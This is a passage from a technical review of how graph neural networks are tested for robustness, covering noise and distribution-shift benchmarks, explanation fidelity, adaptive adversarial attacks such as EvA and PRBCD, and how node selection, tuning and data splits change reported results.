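GRL-Safety's feature noise is harder to connect to a real fault. A language model called Sentence-BERT first turns each node's text into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. The operator then changes every number x to

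x + s × (spread of that number in the training data) × ε,

where s is the noise scale and ε is a fresh random draw from a standard bell curve.

In real data, a product description may be cut short, missing, in another language or attached to the wrong product. Each of these faults still produces the embedding of some actual text, and all missing descriptions produce the same embedding. Independent noise in 768 dimensions, however, mostly produces points that correspond to no text. At scale 2, an altered embedding typically lies about √5, or 2.2, times as far from the centre of the data as a real one. For molecules, the text can be as short as an atom's symbol, and adding noise to the embedding of "C" does not produce the embedding of another element.

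The noise may also be easier for a GNN to handle than a real fault, because message passing averages over neighbours and independent errors partly cancel. If a node and its four neighbours all receive independent noise at scale 2, their plain average has noise at scale 2/√5, or about 0.9. An error that shifts all five by 2 in the same direction is still 2 after averaging. This could happen if a company changed its text encoder or a supplier began writing its descriptions from a template.

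Goel and colleagues tested both patterns. Shifting the average of all node features lowered GAT's community score by 78% on average, while noise that only widened their spread lowered it by 42.5%. The largest shift was 4 and the largest noise setting was 20, so the shift did more harm at a much smaller nominal size. The results of GRL-Safety's feature test are therefore not reliable estimates of how models handle faulty text. A more realistic test would damage the text itself, for example by deleting half of each description, and then compute new embeddings. Independent noise is a more natural model of imprecise measuring instruments than of faulty text.

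### When the data change

Other tests leave each input intact but take the test data from a different source. These tests in GRL-Safety build on GOOD, a 2022 benchmark for node and graph classification by Gui and colleagues. GOOD separates two kinds of distribution shift, covariate shift and concept shift. In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, as when a bank gains many new customers with few payments. In a concept shift, the relation itself changes, as when payments to a certain shop stop being a sign of fraud. GRL-Safety's degree shift follows GOOD's design for covariate shifts.

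On the temporal shift, every model lost at least 9.61 points of accuracy, with OFA losing the least. The loss on the degree shift depended heavily on the network. The foundation model GFT lost 1.4 points on the citation network PubMed and 17.9 on the much larger arXiv network.

Rankings also changed between two knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities, such as a person and a birthplace. The model has to complete facts that involve entities it didn't see in training. Its score is the mean reciprocal rank, where a correct answer counts 1 in first place, 1/2 in second, and 1/10 in tenth. BGRL, which pretrains on graphs without labels, led on WN18RR with 0.231 but scored only 0.088 on FB15K237. OFA led on FB15K237 with 0.186 but came last on WN18RR with 0.075. The leader on WN18RR also depends on the metric, since GraphMAE put the correct answer among its first ten guesses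 54% of the time and BGRL only 44%.

Accuracy may drop on changed data because the new data is harder, not because it differs from the training data. Nodes with few links give a GNN less evidence even if it trained on many nodes like them. On WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, Node2vec lost 21.5 points in the degree-shift test. In the head–tail test, where training wasn't restricted to well-connected nodes, it was 20.9 points less accurate on the fifth of nodes with the fewest links than on the fifth with the most. For LLaGA, the two figures were 14.9 and 9.7. The tests use different training sets and comparison groups, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but most of the drop in the degree-shift test may occur because nodes with few links are harder to classify. To separate the two effects, a tester could train a second model on data like the new data and compare both models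 on the same test nodes.

### Wrong labels and shifted features

Training labels can also be wrong. NoisyGL, a 2024 benchmark, compares methods for learning from wrong labels under a common protocol. GRL-Safety has no such test, although a bank's records will contain undetected frauds labeled "honest".

In real data, wrong labels and changed features often occur together. In *From Phase Transition to Systemic Failure*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) criticise benchmarks such as GOOD for mixing several causes. They use artificial graphs to separate wrong labels from changed features. Each node has six random features, and its label is a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. Links connect nodes with similar features.

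Adding errors to 30% of the training labels raised a GCN's mean squared error only from 3.49 to 3.65. The error was 4.69 at 40%, 5.02 at 50% and 5.23 at 60%, a gradual rise rather than the sharp deterioration near 50% that the abstract describes. Shifting the test features by about five standard deviations did far more damage, increasing error between 48-fold and 316-fold across four GNNs and reducing the correlation between predictions and correct values by 73% to 89%.

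Yan and colleagues conclude that monitoring inputs for drift is a more important safeguard than cleaning labels, but the experiment supports this only weakly. Its label errors average zero, so they largely cancel out in training, whereas undetected frauds all push a model in the same direction. The input shift of five standard deviations is also deliberately extreme, and there is no common scale for comparing it with a given share of wrong labels.

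The GNNs are also poorly suited to this task. An ordinary linear regression on each node's own features could learn the rule almost exactly, with an error of about 0.05 or less, and would stay accurate after the shift because the rule doesn't change. The collapse therefore comes from how these GNNs extrapolate and isn't an unavoidable result of changed data.

### Rare classes and poorly connected nodes

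An average can stay constant while predictions for one group get much worse, as the imbalance test on Cora shows. The table gives per-class recall, averaged separately over the common and rare classes.

| Labels per rare class, relative to the largest class | DeepWalk | GCN | LLaGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 84.0 / 24.4 | 85.8 / 58.3 | 83.6 / 63.9 |
| 1/10 | 84.9 / 7.1 | 87.9 / 41.3 | 85.4 / 54.1 |
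| 1/20 | 85.0 / 1.9 | 89.9 / 24.7 | 87.8 / 37.1 |

If rare classes made up 10% of nodes in use, the GCN's overall accuracy would be about 83% in both the top and bottom rows, even though it would miss two fifths of the rare cases in the top row and three quarters in the bottom row. For a bank, those cases would be fraud. The test changes the number of labels as well as the class balance. If the largest class has 20 labels, a ratio of 1/20 leaves one label for each rare class, and any model may struggle to learn from one example.

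Accuracy gaps between groups also need careful interpretation. Tolokers is a network of workers on a crowdsourcing platform, and the task is to predict which of them the platform banned. GraphMAE was 72.13% accurate on the best-connected workers and 83.49% on the least connected, with no variation between runs. GFT had the same averages as GraphMAE. Both models probably predicted that nobody was banned, in which case the 11-point gap would reflect only the difference in ban rates between the groups.

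On the same network, Guo and colleagues compared how often models flagged workers with and without higher education. The rates differed by 1.1 percentage points for GraphMAE and 9.7 for BGRL, but BGRL was much better at ranking banned workers above others, with an AUROC of 80.4% against 68.9% for GraphMAE. A model that flags almost nobody will have a small gap but be of little use, so a table of subgroup gaps also needs to include how many true cases the model finds in each group.

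### Measuring sensitivity without opening the model

A company that rents a model over the internet can usually see only its answers. Karn, Knechtel and Sinanoglu (2026), in *Black-Box Robustness Probing of Graph Neural Networks for VLSI Circuit Netlists*, propose measuring how strongly those answers react to changes in the input. Their models examine chip designs, where nodes are logic gates and edges are wires, for hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden in a design. They use six measures:

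- The Jacobian norm is the change in output per unit of change in the input, for very small changes.
- The local Lipschitz constant is the steepest such reaction near an input.
- Hessian curvature is how quickly that reaction itself changes.
- The prediction margin is the gap between the outputs for the top two classes.
- The robustness radius is the smallest change that alters the prediction.
- Noise stability is how much the output varies under random noise.

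They also count how many predictions flip after a larger perturbation. This perturbation combines random noise with a search that follows the model's gradients, so it is partly an attack. It changes only node features, not wires.

| Task | Model | Jacobian norm | Clean accuracy | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single gates | GCN | 1.48 | 100% | 84% |
| Single gates | HW2VEC | 1.47 | 99.99% | 46.5% |
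| Single gates | TrojanSAINT | 3.96 | 97.8% | 72% |
| Whole circuits | GCN | 0.0001 | 92.9% | 28.6% |
| Whole circuits | HW2VEC | 0.0001 | 92.9% | 78.6% |
| Whole circuits | TrojanSAINT | 0.0001 | 100% | 92.9% |

The GCN identified every test gate correctly on clean data, yet 84% of the predictions tested flipped. This is strong evidence that accuracy on clean data doesn't imply stability. It doesn't show how often the GCN would fail in use, because the search may change features such as a gate's type and number of inputs to values that no real gate has. The whole-circuit figures come from only 14 circuits.

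The Jacobian norm was a poor guide to flips. The GCN and HW2VEC had almost the same norm on single gates, but nearly twice as many of the GCN's predictions flipped. A model's sensitivity matters only in relation to its margin. To a first approximation, a two-class prediction can't flip until the input has moved by

margin / (√2 × Jacobian norm).

For the GCN's single-gate predictions, clean gates had an average margin of 0.86 and a norm of 0.57, which gives a distance of about 1.1. Trojan gates had a margin of 14.4 and a norm of 2.39, which gives a distance of about 4.3. Karn and colleagues describe Trojan gates as more fragile because their outputs react more strongly, but this rough calculation suggests that clean gates are closer to being misclassified.

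Their reported robustness radius is 20 for every single gate, which would mean that no smaller change can alter the prediction. But 84% of predictions flipped under changes of at most 5. The search for the radius probably missed these flips and stopped at 20. A buyer who uses such measures should check them against observed flips before choosing a model.

### Explanations that change when predictions do not

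Some users rely on the reasons for a prediction as well as the prediction itself. An analyst who must decide whether to freeze an account may see the payments that an explanation method marks as most important. Attribution fidelity is a measure of whether those payments really matter to the model. GRL-Safety's test ranks the edges within two steps of a node and combines two quantities:

score = 2ab / (a + b).

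Here, a is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the tester hides the top-ranked edges, and b is one minus the fall when the tester keeps only those edges.

For example, a model might be 90% confident that an account is fraudulent. If its confidence falls to 50% without the highlighted payments and to 80% with only those payments, a is 0.4, b is 0.9 and the score is 0.55. If the same test with random payments scores 0.04, the explanation's advantage is 0.51. Across eight networks, with the top 10% of edges highlighted, the average advantage was 0.31 for GFT, 0.27 for GraphSAGE and 0.24 for GIT. It was 0.14 or less for each of the other five models tested.

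A high explanation score can reflect a safety weakness in the model. On WikiCS, hiding the 10% of nearby edges that the explanation highlighted lowered GFT's confidence by 58 percentage points, while hiding a random 10% lowered it by less than two. The explanations are informative because the predictions depend on a few edges, which an attacker could target and a random deletion test would rarely remove.

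Faithful explanations can also be unstable. In *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, Li, Geisler and colleagues (2025) searched for small changes to a graph's edges that would preserve a GNN's prediction but alter its explanation as much as possible. They designed the changes to mislead one explanation method, PGExplainer, using full knowledge of both the method and the GNN, but the changes also misled other common methods. An earlier study, V-InFoR, had found explanations fragile even when researchers flipped 20% of edges at random and kept only the graphs whose predictions stayed the same.

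A test that checks only predictions would count all of these graphs as successes. But a changed explanation isn't necessarily wrong, because the model may have based the same prediction on different evidence. A tester could check this by measuring fidelity again on the altered graph. If the new explanation is still faithful, the model is using different evidence, and if it isn't, the explanation method has failed. Either could lead the analyst to investigate the wrong payments.

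### One score or several

Guo and colleagues report each test separately and argue against a single safety score, because the tests affect different parts of a model and produce different rankings. The tests also use different units, and how many points of accuracy are worth a tenth of a point of attribution fidelity depends on what the model is for.

Reporting results separately, however, lets sellers choose the most favorable ones. At least eleven of the twelve models come first on some dataset in some test, so almost any seller could advertise a safety record. For example, Node2vec has the smallest head–tail gap on Amazon Ratings, a network of products, but it is only 38.6% accurate there, compared with 49.2% for GraphSAGE. A score fixed in advance would make such selective reporting harder.

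A buyer also has to choose one model, which requires combining the results. The risk formula already does this by weighting each hazard by its frequency and the harm it causes. The objection to a single score therefore applies only when the weights ignore how the model will be used.

In the corruption table, GAT is more accurate than OFA on clean data and under both kinds of damage, so it is the better choice however the two kinds are weighted. The choice between GIT and UniGraph2 depends on the weights. UniGraph2 has the smaller drop in both tests, so any weighted average of drops would favour it. But GIT has higher clean accuracy and is still 2.2 points more accurate after edge deletion, while UniGraph2 is about one point more accurate under feature noise. If all errors are equally serious and these are the only two hazards, UniGraph2 is the better choice only when feature noise accounts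 for more than about two thirds of the damaged inputs. A benchmark can help buyers make this calculation by publishing accuracy under each kind of damage alongside the drops, and letting buyers supply the weights.

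## Worst-case tests by deliberate attack

A fraudster chooses the payments that help him most. Testers can imitate him by searching the perturbation set for the most damaging alteration and reporting how the model performs on it.

For a model f and a perturbation set P(G), the number they are after is

worst-case accuracy = the lowest accuracy of f on any graph in P(G).

An attack returns one altered graph, and accuracy on that graph can't be lower than the minimum over all allowed alterations, so it is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. In the toy graph, a tester who tried each single change except adding the edge A–D would report that A's label never changed, missing the one change that flips it.

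A successful attack proves that the model has a weakness, provided the original answer is still correct for the altered graph. If the attack fails, that isn't proof of robustness, because the search may have been poor, and a table of results can't distinguish a robust model from a poor search.

Comparisons between models also become less reliable. Suppose the best known attacks leave one model with 70% accuracy and another with 65%. If the true worst cases are 50% and 60%, the first model looks safer only because its testers searched less well.

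### Measuring the damage

Adversarial accuracy is the share of test nodes that the model still classifies correctly after the worst alteration an attack found. Some papers report a misclassification rate instead. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) attack only nodes the model initially classified correctly and report the share it then gets wrong.

Adversarial accuracy and misclassification rate don't add up to 100%. If a model labels 80 of 100 accounts correctly and an attack flips 20 of those labels, the adversarial accuracy is 60 out of 100, or 60%. The misclassification rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%.

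Either figure depends on the budget, so many papers plot a curve. The next table gives invented accuracies for one model under two attacks.

| Budget (share of edges) | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Lowest so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 1% | 74 | 76 | 74 |
| 2% | 70 | 66 | 66 |
| 3% | 68 | 69 | 66 |
| 4% | 62 | 56 | 56 |

The last column shows the tightest bound from the two attacks combined. With a 3% budget, neither attack does as much damage as attack 2 did at 2%, but the bound stays at 66% because an attacker can always leave part of the budget unused.

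Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*) summarise such a curve by the area between it and the accuracy of an MLP, which ignores edges. They stop where the curve falls to the MLP's accuracy, because beyond that point a defender would do better to ignore the edges too. If the MLP is 60% accurate, the curve in the table reaches that level at a budget of 3.6%, and the area is 34.8. A model that was always right would have an area of 40 × 4 = 160, so the score, as a share of that maximum, is 22%. Attack 1 alone would have given the same model 27%, so adding the second attack lowers the score by a fifth.

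### Why the search is hard

The version of Cora-ML in that paper has 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges. A budget of 5% allows 253 changes, and there are about 10¹¹⁴² ways to choose them. Testers can often try each change on its own, so a greedy search makes the most harmful one, then looks for the most harmful second change, and so on. It can miss changes that do harm only in combination.

Gradient-based attacks use calculus to compare many edges at once. An edge is either present or absent, but the attack allows each one any strength between 0 and 1. It calculates how fast the model's output would change as each possible edge's strength began to change, prioritises the most promising edges, and converts them back into whole edges.

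In the toy graph, A's score is 0.70. It starts to fall at a rate of 0.35 as a link to D strengthens from zero, and at 0.25 for a link to C. Extrapolating these rates to a full link predicts that A's score would be 0.35 with D and 0.45 with C, both below the threshold of 0.5. The actual scores are 0.47 and 0.53, so the extrapolation wrongly predicts that the link to C would change A's label.

The effect of adding an edge also depends on which other edges are present. Suppose a fifth account has a score of 0.65. Linking A to this account alone lowers A's score from 0.70 to 0.68. But if A is already linked to D, the same new link raises A's score from 0.47 to 0.51 and restores the correct label. An attack that ranked edges by their separate effects could add both and leave A correctly classified. *EvA* reports several cases of each problem for every node examined in Cora-ML, including edges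 for which the gradient points in the wrong direction.

Accuracy is also hard to optimise directly, because it changes only when a prediction flips and so has no useful gradient. Gradient-based attacks instead maximise a smooth substitute, such as the model's training loss. This can waste the attack budget on predictions that are already wrong.

Evolutionary attacks do not use gradients. EvA starts with 1,024 random lists of edges to change and measures the model's accuracy under each one. In each of 500 rounds, it selects mainly the most damaging lists, combines parts of them into new lists and makes some random changes. It needs only the model's predictions and can directly minimise accuracy, but it requires about half a million evaluations of the model.

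### Seven defences under adaptive attack

In 2022, Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 seemingly effective defences from major conferences and journals, and found that their designers had almost never tested them with adaptive attacks. The designers usually computed an attack on an ordinary GCN, the surrogate model, and then gave the altered graph to the defended model. This test shows whether a defence stops alterations designed for a different model.

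They chose seven defences for closer study, usually the most cited of their kind, taking one from each of five categories and two, Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN, from methods that clean up the graph before training. They chose before running any experiments, so they couldn't pick defences they had already seen fail.

| Defence | How it is supposed to help |
|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features |
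| SVD-GCN | Replaces the graph with a simplified approximation |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaned-up graph along with the model |
| GRAND | Trains on many randomly altered copies of the data |
| GNNGuard | Gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes |
| RGCN | Represents nodes as probability distributions and plays down uncertain features |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the average over neighbours with something closer to a median |

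For each defence, the researchers designed an attack with full knowledge of the model, the data and the defence. Some attacks altered the graph once to harm predictions for all test nodes. In the paper's main comparison on Cora-ML, these attacks could change up to 5% of edges (253) after training or 2.5% (about 127) before training. Other attacks altered the graph separately for each of 120 target nodes, which had between 1 and 25 edges, and could make up to as many changes as the target had edges.

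SVD-GCN's test accuracy fell to 9% when the attack came after training and 24% when it came before. All the other models, including the undefended GCN, stayed above 70% in both tests. Across all budgets, almost half the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others were about equal to it. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their designers had reported. GRAND's advantage was clearer on Citeseer, another citation network, than on Cora-ML.

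The adaptive attacks lowered the area scores by 40% on average compared with attacks transferred from a GCN, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Mujkanovic and colleagues conclude that earlier estimates were roughly 40% too optimistic, but the error is larger when measured against the new scores. For example, if a score falls from 50 to 30, a 40% drop, the old score was 67% too high.

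Knowing about a defence doesn't guarantee a strong attack. SVD-GCN was one of the few defences whose designers had tried an adaptive attack, but theirs did far less damage than the one by Mujkanovic and colleagues. That team needed about half an hour for a first working attack on Jaccard-GCN and three days for one on SVD-GCN, the weakest of the seven defences. A tester who gave up after two days might have reported SVD-GCN as robust.

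The comparison with the GCN favoured the defences. Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned each defence to make it as robust as they could without losing accuracy on clean data. They also point out that researchers have spent years developing attacks specifically for GCNs, so the bound for the GCN is probably closer to its true worst case than the bounds for the defences.

The study doesn't show that the other 42 defences fail. It left out adversarial training, the approach of ten of the surveyed papers, partly because adaptive poisoning attacks on it would take a great deal of computation. Nearly all its experiments used two small citation networks. In a single run on the arXiv network, which has about 170,000 papers, a defence closely related to Jaccard-GCN resisted a borrowed attack to some extent but did slightly worse than an undefended GCN under an adaptive one. Still, the seven defences were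 chosen in advance and all failed or nearly failed, which is good reason to distrust a defence that has withstood only borrowed attacks.

### A minimum test for new defences

Designing an adaptive attack takes skill and time, so Mujkanovic and colleagues published the altered graphs from their experiments as a unit test. Researchers can run a new defence on these graphs without designing their own attack. If even one graph removes the defence's advantage, the defence isn't robust in the worst case.

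Passing the unit test means much less than failing it. In tests of each attack on every model, the attack designed for a particular model did the most damage to it in 15 of 16 cases. SVD-GCN would have partly passed the unit test if the collection hadn't included the graphs designed against it. Any new defence is tested without such graphs, because the collection can't contain attacks designed against a method that didn't yet exist.

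Later researchers have followed the advice unevenly. *GPromptShield* (2026), which proposes a defence for adapting pretrained GNNs to new tasks, uses the collection as a minimum standard. Its version has about 2,700 graphs from Cora-ML and Citeseer, with budgets of up to 15%. The paper adds several standard attacks that predate its defence.

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, cite the 2022 findings but rely on two established attacks and random changes. This is less of a problem than it would be for a new defence, because they compare ordinary GNN designs. They also propose a useful measure of how well attacks carry over from one model to another:

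transferability rate = (accuracy under borrowed attack − accuracy under specific attack) / accuracy under specific attack.

If a model is 72% accurate under a borrowed attack and 60% accurate under one designed for that model, the rate is 0.2, so the borrowed attack overstated the model's robustness by 20%. A negative rate means the borrowed attack did more damage. If both attacks had the same budget, this proves that the attack designed for the model missed a worse alteration, so the rate can also reveal a weak search.

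### How much a better search changes the result

EvA also indicated how far older attacks were from the worst case, lowering accuracy by about 11 percentage points more than the best earlier attack, on average across its experiments. The next table shows results for a GCN on Cora-ML that was 81.1% accurate before any attack. The test included nodes that were absent during training, and the budget is a share of the edges that touch the nodes under attack. PRBCD is the leading gradient-based attack, and the cap in the last column stops any node's degree from growing by more than half.

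| Budget | PRBCD | EvA | EvA with cap per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76.4 | 74.8 | 75.1 |
| 2% | 73.2 | 69.0 | 69.8 |
| 5% | 66.5 | 53.0 | 60.2 |
| 10% | 58.5 | 42.0 | 56.1 |
| 15% | 52.7 | 37.7 | 54.2 |
| 20% | 47.2 | 35.4 | 52.9 |

With a budget of 5% of the edges, EvA did about as much damage as PRBCD did with 15%. In attacks on single nodes, with up to ten changes per node, PRBCD failed to flip 16 of the targets, while EvA failed on only two. A test using PRBCD alone would have counted at least 14 nodes as robust to ten changes only because its search was too weak. PRBCD did better when the budget was a single edge, where interactions between changes don't matter.

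Small choices within an attack can matter as much as the choice between attacks. With a budget of 10%, a basic evolutionary search left the GCN 76.9% accurate when it targeted a smooth substitute for accuracy, and 48.3% accurate when it targeted accuracy itself. On the arXiv network, where the search space is much larger, EvA left the model 65.2% accurate at a budget of 5%. Accuracy fell to 51.6% when EvA attacked small groups of nodes one after another.

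EvA also kept finding more damaging alterations when it had more time or memory, whereas PRBCD hardly improved. A robustness figure therefore depends on how much computing the tester used, and papers should report that alongside the alteration budget. EvA's results are also upper bounds on robustness and would probably fall further with a longer search.

The gap between the attacks in the table ranges from 1.6 points at the smallest budget to 16.5 at 10%, so it would be wrong to correct older figures by subtracting 11 points. The gap nearly disappeared when all nodes were present during training. At a budget of 15%, the GCN was then 58.7% accurate under EvA and 60.5% under PRBCD. The 2022 study also trained its models on the whole graph, so its figures may need a smaller correction than those from tests with new nodes.

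Some of the extra damage may not reflect mistakes, because the correct answer may have changed for some nodes that gained many links. At a budget of 10%, the cap per node raises accuracy under EvA from 42.0% to 56.1%, so over a third of the damage depended on adding many links around single nodes.

Comparisons between models seem to have held up better than the accuracy figures themselves. Training a GCN on graphs attacked by PRBCD raised its accuracy at a 10% budget by 5.6 points under PRBCD and 7.1 points under EvA. The trained model's accuracy was still only 49.1% under EvA, compared with 64.1% under PRBCD. Soft-Median-GDC, one of the more successful defences in the 2022 study, also did well against EvA. EvA needed a budget of at least 20% to make it less accurate than an MLP, compared with about 5% for many other models.

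### How much the attacker should know

Researchers disagree about whether adaptive attacks with full knowledge of the model are the right test. Researchers usually distinguish three levels of access. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has the training data and labels and can use them to train a surrogate model. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only observe the model's outputs, although definitions vary.

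Ngo and colleagues call full knowledge a strong and often unrealistic assumption. Their benchmark covers the practical case where neither attacker nor defender knows the other's model or strategy, and it excludes attacks tailored to a particular defence. Under these conditions, GNNGuard was the best defence on homophilous graphs, with about 5% of target nodes misclassified after one change to the graph. GNNGuard lost much of its reported advantage in the 2022 study, but the two results are consistent because that study tested it against an attacker who knew how it worked.

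Ngo and colleagues also ran PRBCD directly on the defended models and found only marginal differences from the version that used a surrogate. This is weak evidence that keeping a model secret matters little, because the direct attack may have searched badly despite having full access to the model. Mujkanovic and colleagues warn that standard gradient-based attacks can perform poorly on defended models, since some defences make the gradients unstable or uninformative.

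EvA, by contrast, uses only the model's outputs, yet it did more damage than attacks that use the model's internals. *GraphTextack* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2026) also uses an evolutionary search, against GNNs that work with language models. It adds new nodes without using the model's internals or a surrogate, and it outperformed 12 other methods on five datasets. In the intrusion tests of Galli and colleagues, the attackers couldn't see even the detector's outputs, yet they hid most of one botnet's traffic.

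The number of times an attacker can query a model therefore matters as much as access to its internals. The model's owner can easily run EvA's half a million evaluations, but a fraudster who had to make real payments and wait for the bank's reaction could make very few queries.

Mujkanovic and colleagues accept that real attackers are unlikely to know everything, so borrowed attacks are relevant to security. They still prefer tests that give the attacker full knowledge, because these give the tightest bound and because a model that withstands the strongest attacks is less likely to have weaknesses that a real attacker could find. Theirs is the better argument when the question is whether a defence works at all, since a defence that works only while nobody knows about it gives little protection once its designers publish it.

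A bank that wants to estimate its losses also needs the test in which attackers have limited knowledge. Suppose its detector misses 5% of camouflaged accounts when fraudsters rely on a surrogate model, and 15% when they know the real one. If there is a 10% chance that the model leaks, the expected miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 15% = 6%. If the chance is 50%, the expected miss rate is 10%. The difference between the two test results shows how much the bank's safety depends on keeping the model secret, which readers can't learn from a benchmark that reports only one of them.

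## How the choice of test nodes, splits and tuning changes the result

Two testers can run the same attack on the same kind of model and publish different figures, because they also choose which nodes to attack, which nodes to train on and how carefully to tune the model first. Ngo and colleagues describe how differently the designers of six well-known attacks tested them. Nettack's designers averaged their results over five random splits of the data but published neither the splits nor the spread of the results, and PRBCD's designers never compared their attack with Nettack. Ngo and colleagues therefore tested the six attacks, a simple attack of their own, four ordinary GNNs and nine defences using one common procedure.

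### The procedure, step by step

1. Split the nodes at random into 10% for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. Do this five times.
2. For each split, train the model with every combination of settings on a fixed list, and keep the combination that does best on the validation nodes. The graph is still unaltered. The list has 2,187 combinations for a GCN and 48 for GNNGuard.
3. Train the model three times with the chosen settings.
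4. Pick 50 test nodes that the trained model classifies correctly: the ten with the most edges, the ten with the fewest, the ten with the highest margin, the ten with the lowest, and ten at random.
5. Attack each of these nodes separately, with one to five changes. The published attacks use a surrogate, either a GCN or a simplified version of one.
6. For evasion, run the trained model on the altered graph. For poisoning, retrain the model on the altered graph with the same settings.
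7. Report the share of target nodes that the model now gets wrong.

Each figure for one model, attack, network and budget thus averages 5 × 3 × 50 = 750 attacks, except on the largest network. Ngo and colleagues give a total of 453,461 runs, counting each batch of 50 attacks as one run, and tuning accounts for almost four fifths of them. (The rows of their tables add up to only about 433,000. The printed totals also include a column that counts settings, and 6,750 runs that the team planned but did not carry out. This doesn't affect the results.)

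Retraining usually helped the attacker. In the averages for one change on Cora, all nine defences did worse against poisoning than against evasion, although Ngo and colleagues, who reported those averages, write that poisoning is easier to defend against.

*Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021) had standardised attack tests five years earlier. It sets precise limits for attackers and defenders, includes graphs of different sizes, and has public leaderboards that are updated with new results. According to Ngo and colleagues, it mainly covers attacks that alter the graph once, after training, to lower overall accuracy, and it leaves out attacks on chosen nodes, poisoning, and the comparison of homophilous with heterophilous graphs. The older benchmark therefore suits a bank that fears sabotage of its whole fraud detector, while the newer one is closer to the case of a fraudster who only wants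 his own account to pass.

The newer benchmark's printed algorithm scores a node 1 if the model still classifies it correctly after the attack and 0 otherwise, then reports the average as the attack's success rate. That average is the share of attacks that failed, so anyone who follows the algorithm as printed will get the wrong numbers. The published results must use the opposite score, because they rise with the budget. For example, Nettack's figure against a GCN on Cora goes from 29.6% with one change to 63.7% with five. The scoring lines are probably a mistake in the write-up.

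A second discrepancy could matter more. According to the text, tuning uses no test data, but the printed tuning algorithm passes the test nodes to the training function. The main algorithm instead passes the validation nodes, which determine when training stops. If the released code followed the printed tuning algorithm, test nodes would influence the choice of settings, so anyone reusing the benchmark should check the code.

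### Which nodes the tester attacks

Most earlier tests copied Nettack's selection of 40 nodes: the ten correctly classified nodes with the highest margin, the ten with the lowest, and 20 at random. Such a sample may contain hardly any nodes with many edges, which are harder to attack. Under poisoning attacks on three citation networks, the four ordinary GNNs misclassified only 5% to 28% of the best-connected group of nodes, even without any defence.

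The next table shows how the rate varies with degree. Each rate is an average over three strong attacks (Nettack, PRBCD and FGA, a fast gradient-based method) and the same four GNNs. The attacks make their alterations after training.

| Edges of the target node | Misclassified, Cora | Misclassified, Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 3 | 79% | 71% |
| 5 | 61% | 47% |
| 8 | 50% | 26% |
| 10 | 31% | 35% |
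| 12 | 47% | 19% |
| 14 | 6% | 0% |

The decline is uneven, and the figures for higher degrees vary a lot between runs, but the overall pattern matches what simple averaging would produce. Five new neighbours make up 71% (5/7) of the average for a node that had one edge, and 19% (5/26) for a node that had 20.

The finding therefore depends on using the same attack budget for every node. When Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked single nodes, they allowed as many changes as the target had edges, so a node with 20 edges could gain 20 new neighbours, which would make up almost half of its average. The low rates show that well-connected nodes withstand five changes, which is useful if an attacker can make only five, but a fraudster who runs a busy shop can probably make more.

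Adding the two degree groups to the selection lowered misclassification rates by 9.8 percentage points on average. The largest difference was for PGD against a GCN on PubMed, a third citation network. With three changes per node after training, the rate was 67.8% without the degree groups and 40.9% with them. The order of the attacks was much more stable. An attack's average rank among the seven moved by more than one place in only five of 56 comparisons.

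Ngo and colleagues conclude that tests which ignore degree overstate how fragile GNNs are. This is true of well-connected nodes, but their own selection isn't representative either. The ten best-connected nodes determine 20% of the result, although they are less than 0.5% of Cora's roughly 2,170 test nodes. The example below applies both selections to one model, using invented rates.

| Group | Misclassified | Older selection | Newer selection |
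|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree | 10% | – | 10 nodes |
| Lowest degree | 70% | – | 10 nodes |
| Highest margin | 20% | 10 nodes | 10 nodes |
| Lowest margin | 90% | 10 nodes | 10 nodes |
| Random | 50% | 20 nodes | 10 nodes |
| Average | | 52.5% | 48% |

Only the random group estimates the attack's success rate on a typical correctly classified node, and neither average matches it here. The other groups are still worth testing because they show where a model is weak. A benchmark should report them separately so that a bank can weight each group by how common such accounts are among its customers.

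### What tuning and splits change

An organisation that deploys a GNN will normally tune it first, but many attack studies used fixed settings. Ngo and colleagues tested models with both tuned and fixed settings. Across all the tests, tuning changed the misclassification rate by 5.2 percentage points on average, with changes ranging from a fall of 18.5 points to a rise of 20.8. The clearest case is GIN, a GNN design, under poisoning by SGA, an attack that searches only the target's surroundings. Tuning raised the misclassification rate there by 15.27 points, averaged over five budgets on Cora and Citeseer.

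Tuning increased vulnerability more often than it reduced it on Cora and Citeseer, but it made GraphSAGE more robust on PubMed. Tuning may increase vulnerability because settings are chosen only for accuracy on clean data, and those settings may make a model more sensitive to a node's neighbours. It may also raise measured vulnerability by changing which nodes are attacked. The procedure attacks only nodes that a model classifies correctly, so a more accurate model is also tested on some difficult nodes that a weaker one misclassifies. A tester could separate these effects by attacking only nodes that both versions classify correctly.

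Unlike the choice of nodes, tuning also changed the ranking of the attacks. The team's simple attack did 9.15 points less damage to tuned GIN and GraphSAGE models than to untuned ones, and it fell 2.7 places in the ranking of seven. Someone who tested only untuned models would have overrated it.

The split of the data and the random start of training also affect the result. When Nettack made one change per node against GIN on PubMed, the average misclassification rate was 33.6%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points over the 15 runs. A test on a single split could easily have given 11% or 56%. Readers may miss this variation in the paper's summary table, which gives the mean for undefended GCNs as a percentage but the spread as a fraction. For one attack on Cora, the table shows 13.20 ± 0.04, while the appendix shows 13.20 ± 4.33. With spreads of this size, many attacks are effectively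 tied, such as Nettack at 29.6% and PGD at 29.3% against a GCN on Cora.

### A simple attack as a check on the others

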